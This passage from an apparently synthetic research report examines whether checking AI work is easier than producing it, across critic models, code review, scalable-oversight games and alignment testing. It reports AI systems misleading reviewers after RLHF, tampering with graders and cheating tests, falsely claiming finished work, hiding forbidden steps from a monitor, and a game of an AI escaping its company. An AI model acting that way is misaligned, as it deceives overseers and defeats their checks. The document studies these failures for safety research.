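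Model critics also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, but more than unaided people. Every program in both test sets contained a bug, so the experiment measured how often reviewers missed errors but not how often they would reject a correct program.

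In a further test, the critic reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without any criticism gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This difference overstates how much the criticisms improved people's judgment, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, which probably contained more flawed answers to begin with. The second raters could also have believed mistaken criticisms, and there was no ground truth to check their ratings against.

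### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A critic can help a person only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model, which they called generating, discriminating and critiquing. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

- *Generating* is the average quality of a single answer.
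- *Discriminating* is the quality of the better of two answers, when the model picks the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critiquing* is the quality of the better of two answers, when the model writes a criticism of each, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious one wins.

Discriminating minus generating is close to the gap Song and colleagues later defined (Section 1), but uses a choice between two answers instead of a filter. Critiquing minus generating measures how much a person gains from the model's explanations. Discriminating minus critiquing is positive when the model can tell that an answer is bad but can't show a person why.

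The researchers ran the comparison on summaries and on four tasks with exact answers, where a program did the checking instead of a person. In an addition problem, for example, a criticism identifies one wrong digit, and the checker only has to work out that digit. In 3SAT (Section 4), a criticism identifies one condition that the proposed values fail to satisfy. Checking the criticism takes much less work than checking the whole answer.

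Models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except on tasks they could not do at all. They were better at discriminating than at critiquing on summaries and 3SAT, but worse on addition and a reading test. On summaries, this gap stayed about the same as models grew, so larger models did not get better at explaining the flaws they could detect.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap may be harmless, since a model could recognise a careless labeler's writing style and mark the summary down without having found a particular mistake. The measure also slightly favours critiquing, because a model can offer a criticism it doubts and let the person decide. For summaries, the labelers' judgments were the ground truth for all three abilities, although the planted flaws had shown how much labelers miss.

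### Training against human approval

Training a model to please reviewers may produce more of the kinds of error they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. They had people judge answers from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

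The reading test used 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage, and could see the model's answer and its argument. Reading the whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes. The correct answers came from three to five earlier readers who had no time limit. In the programming test, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. A full set of tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was actually correct.

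The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts and the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated on questions both versions of the model got wrong.

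| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than chance. By the *T*/*F* rule from Section 1, a reviewer who accepts every correct answer multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 2.1 at a false positive rate of 46.7%, but by only 1.4 at 70.2%.

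Less effort by the reviewers does not explain the change. The reading group used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programming group spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had changed. The trained reading model made up statistics or picked out misleading passages, and its arguments were consistent, while the original model had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed all the tests the reviewers thought of, so the reviewers could neither read the code easily nor expose its errors by testing it.

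The design of the experiment partly explains the programming result. In a pilot, the reviewers had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This makes it less surprising that the model then misled reviewers who relied on such tests. The Chatbot Arena votes are a better guide to ordinary practice, because developers use such votes. The false positive rate rose by about as much with them as with the ratings of similar arguments. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

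The study measured accuracy under a deadline, which is how companies collect many of their ratings. People with an hour for each passage would make fewer mistakes, and the study cannot show whether the effect would persist with that much time.

### Reviewing code at work

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before merging. Reviewers at work don't have a three-minute limit, but the number of pull requests waiting for them is growing.

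*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as written by AI.

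The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%, and people approved about half without comment throughout. If these shares start from the same period as the volume figure, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review at the end as at the start.

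Once a person had started reviewing, a pull request labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge than others of similar size by the same developer. This includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. The number of revision rounds was about the same, so extra rounds don't explain the delay. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues' finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do take part often steer the AI agent instead of judging its code independently.

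Quality seemed to hold up at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (a *revert*) fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because if reviewers had started letting through many changes that immediately broke things, developers would have had to undo them.

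Reviewers may have become less accurate even if the revert rate stays flat, because the rate counts only the bad changes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Suppose 5% of merged changes are bad and developers revert 40% of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the bad share rises to 8% and developers revert only 25% of them, the rate is still 2%. The share they revert could well fall that much if fewer people read the code, or if developers repair bad changes with new ones instead of undoing them. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would be without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell from their data whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Merge rates are even weaker evidence of reviewers' accuracy, because lenient reviewers raise them.

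The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its gains in output as an upper limit rather than as typical. The study measured time and volume, and found that writing got much faster while human checking did not. It did not score the reviewers' verdicts against a ground truth.

Another experiment used developers' judgments as the ground truth for testing automatic checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether developers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose tests sometimes reject correct solutions (Section 4). Four experienced developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be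 Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The proportion ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers.

Maintainers make mistakes too, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the same projects had already adopted, and used those verdicts as a baseline. In a hypothetical example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human patches, they would be wrongly rejecting about 30% of good work. A model whose patches they accepted 35% of the time would then get a corrected score of 50% (35 divided by 70). METR's finding that about half would fail already includes this adjustment.

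The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than the tests. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, lists poor code quality among the reasons for rejection, alongside code that broke something else or did not do its main job. So a rejected patch may still have been correct in the sense used in earlier sections. METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do, because the agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, as a human developer would.

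### Judging research

Research papers take longer to check than code, and no test can settle whether a paper is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the researchers who wrote each paper grade the agent's work. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits.

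The authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were highly confident in their verdicts. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. Both reviewers found the writing almost impossible to understand.

The reviewers were unusually well qualified, having spent months on the same question, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and say they welcome a second opinion from other experts. Each review took days of expert time, which is less than the months the original research took but about as long as the agent needed to produce a paper. On this evidence, checking research has a much smaller time advantage over producing it when an AI does the research than when a person does.

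Ordinary peer review is quicker but much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures would hold if, for example, each committee accepted 24 of 100 papers and only 12 were the same. Each would then have accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, making 24 disagreements.

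Repeated attempts can also easily get weak work past an unreliable reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If a committee accepted a weak paper one time in ten, the chance that it would accept at least one of ten weak papers would be 65%. This is best-of-*n* (Section 5) with a conference as the verifier.

The agents also used AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues take the rejections as a hint that models judge research better than they do it, but add that the reviewers' accuracy remains unknown. Both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper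 would have seemed just as accurate.

### Which kind of ease each study measured

The table sets the studies side by side. "Flawed work that passed" corresponds to false acceptance and "sound work rejected" to false rejection.

| Study | Who judged, and time taken | Ground truth | Flawed work that passed | Sound work rejected | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid labelers, no limit | Flaw planted by the summary's writer | Labelers missed 73% of planted flaws, or 55% with model criticisms | No rate, but 27–29% of criticisms were invalid | Accuracy, with a check on time |
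| McAleese and colleagues | Paid programmers, about 50 minutes | Bug known in advance | People missed more inserted bugs than models did | No rate, since every program had a bug | Accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | 35 readers, 3 minutes; 10 students, 10 minutes | Untimed readers; full set of tests | 41–47% rising to 65–70% (reading); 30% rising to 48% (code) | No separate rate | Accuracy under a deadline |
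| He and colleagues | The company's developers, no limit | None | Unknown | Unknown | Elapsed time and volume |
| METR | Four maintainers | Their own verdicts, adjusted by human patches | About half of the code that passed the tests | Used only for the adjustment | Accuracy of the tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors, days | Their own verdicts | Unknown | Unknown | Quality of the agents' papers |

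Two of the six studies compared both time and accuracy, but neither compared checking with producing. Saunders and colleagues compared people with and without help, and Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after RLHF. Showing a generation-verification gap in people would require comparing the same people's accuracy at judging and at producing, and none of the six studies did this. Sun and colleagues' test with 195 Americans came closest (Section 2). In that test, people were more accurate at solving problems than at grading flawed solutions.

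### When the model outgrows the judge

Reviewers sometimes have to judge answers that are beyond their own ability. One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that each model will expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge only has to follow the argument.

McAleese and colleagues describe earlier debate results with human judges as promising but artificial. Debate helped people answer multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories they had not read, and judges were more often right when the debaters were more persuasive. Those experiments, all from 2024 or before, made judging harder by withholding the text. Quotations from a text help a judge who can't see it more than they help one who lacks the skill to follow a proof. Saunders and colleagues describe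 the results of still earlier trials, with human debaters, as mixed.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the gap in ability widens, using models in every role. They set up four games between a *Guard*, which tries to catch its opponent, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it:

- In *Debate*, the Guard judges an argument between two models.
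- In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In *Wargames*, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

They measured general ability by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. They also gave each model separate Elo scores as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Skill at a game need not rise at the same rate as general ability, so a model that is 400 points weaker overall may be much closer to its opponent in a particular game, or further behind.

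The paper also covers *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points ahead in one step succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between makes two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time, for 58% overall. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%, so nesting helps only where the game favours the Guard.

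For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates for nested oversight of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who flipped a coin would be right in half of all single debates, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks.

The trend with ability is more encouraging for debate. On a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, and stronger judges did better. The debaters argue against each other, so gains in skill on both sides may cancel out. If this held for human judges, one of fixed ability would do no worse as the debating models improved. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their hidden functions worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of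 weaker models.

None of the judges in these games was a person, and a Chatbot Arena score is a crude measure of ability because it reflects what the website's visitors prefer. The debate game also assumes that the two models oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. They add that some wrong positions may be easier to argue for than the right ones.

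## What the measured gaps imply for checking alignment

Researchers study debate and nested oversight mainly to help solve *alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. Several alignment plans rely on people or weaker models checking work they could not have produced themselves. How strongly the measured gaps support these plans depends on what a developer has to check.

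### Outputs, research and dispositions

Sometimes a developer has to check a single output, for example to decide whether a program the model wrote works and does nothing harmful. At other times the developer has to check alignment research, such as a study claiming that a new training method makes models more honest. The most ambitious check is of a model's *dispositions*, meaning how it would behave in all the situations it may meet, including ones nobody has tried.

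Nearly all the experiments in Sections 2 to 7 tested how well people or models check outputs. The closest evidence on checking research is that experts rejected two AI-written papers on questions they had worked on themselves (Section 7), but this did not measure anyone's error rate. None of the experiments tested whether a verifier could tell an aligned model from a misaligned one. The oversight games came closest, because one model tried to get something past another, but the researchers had assigned the roles.

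A verifier can read a whole output, but it can only infer a model's disposition from samples of the model's behaviour or from its internal activations. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing any harm. The reviewer could therefore judge every conversation correctly and still be wrong about the model. Raising the chance of seeing harm to 95% would require reading about 30,000 conversations. If the model then holds a million conversations a day, it does harm about 100 times a day.

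### The case for delegating alignment research

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He meant an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People would not have to solve every alignment problem themselves, and the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts.

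The plan relies on evaluation often being easier than generation. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and he asked what the best of 100 or a million sampled ideas would look like. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

This is best-of-*n* with a person as the verifier, so a larger pool of ideas doesn't make the accepted ones more reliable (Section 5). If one idea in 1,000 is good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones, about 8% of the ideas she accepts are good.

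In the discussion below his post, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people would accept no bad proposals, though they could reject some good ones because a model can always generate more. He thought this version was probably false. He was generally optimistic about the weaker version, in which people are better at evaluating proposals with AI help than at generating them with the same help.

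Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives an example of such help. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. The experiments on outputs support this. Model criticisms helped labelers find more of the flaws planted in summaries, although the labelers still missed more than half (Section 7).

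### Programs that halt and goods that disappoint

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that verification is not easier than generation in general. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. He thinks people get the opposite intuition from problems like those in Cook's examples (Section 1). Those problems belong to the class NP, which is defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

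One commenter replied that a customer who asks for a halting program can send back a program she can't assess and ask for a simpler one. She would do the same with a pile of sand that was supposed to be more than six inches tall but seems to be almost exactly six inches. This is rejection sampling with a strict verifier, and proof assistants work the same way (Section 4).

Wentworth answered that a generator may be looking for candidates that fool the customer. If she asks for another candidate when she is unsure, she lowers her false positive rate only for errors that make her hesitate, not for errors in work she wrongly feels sure about. She also lowers her true positive rate.

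Software security shows how both sides can be partly right. A defender has to inspect a whole program, because an attacker can hide a vulnerability anywhere in it. But a claim that a particular vulnerability exists is usually easy to check, because the claimant can demonstrate an attack. A defender can therefore use a second model to search for flaws. It is still hard to know when the search is complete, just as it is hard to prove that a problem has no solution (Section 1).

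Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had debated the matter in 2022 below Leike's post. Wentworth argued that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents a reviewer would accept as good alignment proposals would actually be good, since that is a further demanding requirement. Another commenter illustrated this with 2²⁰⁰ proposals that look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ that are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones would then be correct about once in 10³⁰ draws.

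Christiano objected that the argument applies just as well to proposals that people write, and it isn't true that nearly all of people's convincing proposals are worthless. Authors don't draw documents at random, so counting documents is a poor way to estimate the odds that a given author's proposal is correct. The odds depend on what the author was trying to do or, if the author is a model, on what its training rewarded. Wentworth thought that this favours people, who can examine their own reasoning as well as their finished proposal, and that an AI could more easily fake a reasoning process that people could follow.

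Christiano also predicted that fooling a reviewer would be easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that doing good work would quickly become easier as reviews grew longer and included informed critics. The study in which training on human approval raised false acceptance gave reviewers three or ten minutes (Section 7), so it supports the first half of the prediction and doesn't test the second.

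In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this question. He suggested that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk may hold a screen at an angle that makes its owner's neck sore hours later. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, companies have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for.

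Christiano did not reply there, so most of the replies came from other researchers. Mark Xu said that the post misdescribed Christiano's views, and that telling whether a chair is comfortable is still much easier than building one. Rohin Shah pointed out that Wentworth had argued against the claim that verification is easy, when the claim at issue is that verification is easier than generation. A refrigerator's hidden flaws are evidence against that claim only if noticing them is harder than building a better refrigerator from scratch.

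Shah distinguishes a generation-verification gap from a low error rate. Wentworth thinks the error rate is what matters, because people cannot safely delegate an AI system's alignment if even one property they need to survive that system is hard to verify. His possible examples of such properties include whether the system strategically deceives people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" extends to new cases as ours does.

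Xu argued that deception covers many behaviours rather than being a single property that people either can or can't verify. Developers can detect some of these behaviours, and by catching the simpler ones they would learn whether their training tends to produce deceptive models. They could then change the training or study the kinds that are harder to detect.

Shah also thought that the case for delegating depends little on the claim about verification. Suppose people have to align an AI four times as smart as themselves and already have one that is twice as smart. If the existing AI is aligned, its help should improve their chances. If it isn't, they have already failed at an easier task, and more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. His argument assumes that progress comes in modest steps, and people would still have to find out whether the existing AI is aligned.

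### Conditions that the experiments took for granted

The experiments could measure verifiers well because of four features that alignment work often lacks.

| Feature of the experiments | Single output | Alignment research | Model's dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the right verdict | Often | Sometimes, after later work | Mainly when they planted the fault themselves |
| The property shows in one answer | Usually | Partly, since a conclusion can rest on many studies | No |
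| Nobody selected the errors to pass the check | Until developers train on the verdicts | Until developers train on reviewers' approval | Until developers train or redesign the model to pass |
| An average error rate is good enough | When mistakes are cheap to fix | When later work can correct mistakes in time | Not when one failure could be irreversible |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why these features are hard to recover. The researchers assume throughout that the AI agents doing the research are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. They worry that the agents would still produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next model is safe.

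The true test of alignment is whether a deployed model takes harmful actions, but developers can't safely run that test on a powerful model. They instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a *fuzzy task* because it has no clear criterion of success and experts can reasonably disagree. Checking a proof or the code for an experiment is a *crisp* task. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but the dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

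Training on human approval makes this worse by favouring the errors that reviewers miss (Section 7). Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example, an agent names the file containing a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", so the tested model can learn the test's purpose from the file name.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them drop the idea. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. Christiano is less pessimistic, because he thinks researchers can almost certainly do laboratory studies beforehand of models that exploit flaws in their reward, and measure whether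 a remedy works.

### Retrying until a model passes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a good test passes 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but the training method produces an aligned model only 5% of the time. The developers train a model, test it, and start again whenever it fails. This is rejection sampling applied to whole models instead of answers.

Of 1,000 candidate models, 50 are aligned and 950 are not. On average, the test passes 47.5 of the aligned models and 95 of the misaligned ones, so only a third of the models that pass are aligned.

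By the measures in this report, the test is excellent. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, passing it multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9.5, and its verifier gain is 28 points. Yet the developers still end up with a misaligned model two times out of three. Raising accuracy from 5% to 33% would be a fine result on a homework problem, but in deciding whether to deploy a powerful model, the remaining two-thirds chance of misalignment matters far more than the gain.

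The share of passing models that are aligned depends on both the test and the training method. The table gives this share, assuming the test passes 95% of aligned models.

| Aligned share of candidates | Test passes 10% of misaligned models | Test passes 1% of misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 49% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Improving the training method helps as much as improving the test. If 5% of candidate models are aligned, the test would have to pass no more than about 0.56% of the misaligned ones for at least 90% of the models that pass to be aligned. Showing with 95% confidence that the test meets this standard would require testing about 540 misaligned models and having none pass. Researchers would need to know that all of these models were misaligned, and the models would have to resemble those that a real training run produces.

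The developers need seven attempts on average to pass the test, but if every candidate were aligned, 95% of attempts would pass. Developers who publish only the successful test therefore hide the best evidence that their method rarely works. If they record every attempt and know the test's two error rates, they can estimate what share of candidates are aligned, though only roughly from seven attempts.

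This assumes that every candidate comes from the same process and that developers use the test only to accept or reject candidates. If they train models on the test's results, or keep adjusting the method until a model passes, they also select for misaligned models that pass. The 10% then rises, much as best-of-*n* selection favours wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. A model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it would raise the figure further.

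### Models that misbehave and can judge the misbehaviour

A model may be better at judging its behaviour than at behaving well. METR has described coding agents that tampered with the program scoring their work instead of improving their solutions, and could report afterwards that this went against their instructions. This gap is between judging and acting rather than between judging and answering, and in such cases the model does not fail because it doesn't know the rule.

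According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. If the same models reliably recognise cheating in a transcript, a second copy of the model could catch much of it. But calculating a gap would also require each model's true and false positive rates on transcripts of its own behaviour, including honest ones.

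*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that a separate instance of the model, told not to trust existing descriptions of the work, gives a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases, with systematic limitations. Redwood Research also has the impression that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it matches what reviewers' rising false acceptance rates showed in small models.

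To test a verifier on dispositions, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can train a fault into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it, much as the bugs and summary flaws in Section 7 were planted to test verifiers on outputs. The audit should also include models without a planted fault, so that an auditor can't get a perfect score by always reporting one.

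Even a well-designed audit shares a weakness with the planted bugs, because people chose and planted the fault. The faults that matter in practice are those that remain after a developer's own training and testing. Missing a planted fault is therefore strong evidence against the auditors' method, but finding it shows only that they can catch faults of roughly that kind.

### Automated alignment researchers

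The best direct evidence on AI systems doing alignment research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). (This is a different Chen from the one in Sections 3 and 6.) Agents that Anthropic built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, flattering the user, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

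Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote up a proposed training method, and then used it to train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions, learn from a stronger model's outputs or use a larger model to create training data.

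A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The relative gap in Section 1 has the same form. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. A method that closed 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 20% on a third would score 50% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

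Chen and colleagues checked in two ways whether the improvement was real. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on it. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in simulated adversarial situations over several turns. The chosen method did better than the untrained model in almost every case, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

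On seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

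These are impressive results for generation, but people had already done the verification by choosing and validating the benchmarks, and the team picked faults that were already measurable. The experiment therefore supports part of Leike's plan by showing that agents can produce useful alignment methods when a trusted check exists. It does not test whether people or models can assess alignment research for which no benchmark exists, the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

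Even here, some agents tried to get past the check. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs (about 38), and the team excluded these. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score, which is best-of-*n* applied to noise. Others built training data to imitate the benchmarks, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. Models tend to accept answers that resemble their own (Section 3), so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%.

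An audit provides independent evidence only if nobody optimises against it. Nobody used Petri to choose a method in the main experiment, so it was a fair test there. In a later week-long run on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, the agents worked directly to improve the Petri scores. The scores improved, but they were no longer independent evidence that the models had changed in the intended way.

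Anthropic also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, which brought its scores close to those of the released model. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults they measured and provides little evidence about alignment overall.

An earlier Anthropic project, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, gave agents a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents again outperformed human researchers. An automatically generated summary, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), gives the result as 97% of the "performance gap". This measure usually compares the strong model's accuracy with that of its weak supervisor and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, so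 it can be calculated only where correct answers exist. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring, which would have been harder to notice without those answers.

### Independent checks and shared mistakes

The measured gaps give some reason for optimism even where a check is weak, because a small difference between *T* and *F* improves the odds (Section 1) and developers can combine several tests. In the earlier example, a third of the models that passed the test were aligned. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 83% of the models that pass both are aligned.

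Some experiments suggest how developers might find tests that fail in different ways. Verifiers from another model family (Section 3) and weighted combinations of weak verifiers (Section 5) both outperformed self-verification. Chen and colleagues found that agents' improvements carried over to other tests when they optimised a varied set of benchmarks, but not when they optimised a single one. For safety, developers might combine tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activations and an examination of its training data. A model would then have to mislead several quite different methods at once.

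Verifiers can also improve with training, as DeepSeek's proof checker did. If better training methods raise the aligned share of candidates from 5% to 50%, then even with the single test, only about one in ten models that pass would be misaligned. The automated researchers could contribute mainly by making aligned candidates more common, so that the final check has fewer misaligned ones to catch.

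The second test helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the aligned share after both is 49% instead of 83%. If all of them pass, the second test adds nothing. Tests that seem different may still fail for the same reason, such as a model noticing that it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in combining research results. Suppose developers initially give a model a 5% chance of being aligned, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. If the studies are independent, they raise the chance to 98%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single study, which raises the chance to just under 10%. The overall assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if each study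 reports its own uncertainty correctly.

Studies by AI agents may be more likely to depend on the same assumptions, because many agents share the same weights, training data and methods. Agents can also produce far more studies than human researchers, which makes it harder for a person to trace which results share an assumption. A large number of agreeing studies would then look like strong evidence even when they all depend on the same one.

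One proposed experiment would measure how much different checks overlap by training a model against only one of several methods for detecting misbehaviour. Researchers would then measure how much misbehaviour remains and how much worse the other methods have become at catching it. If the other methods still catch it, developers could train against some checks and keep the rest out of training as evidence of how the model behaves. If the other methods also fail, passing them would be little evidence of whether training had made the model better behaved or only harder to catch.
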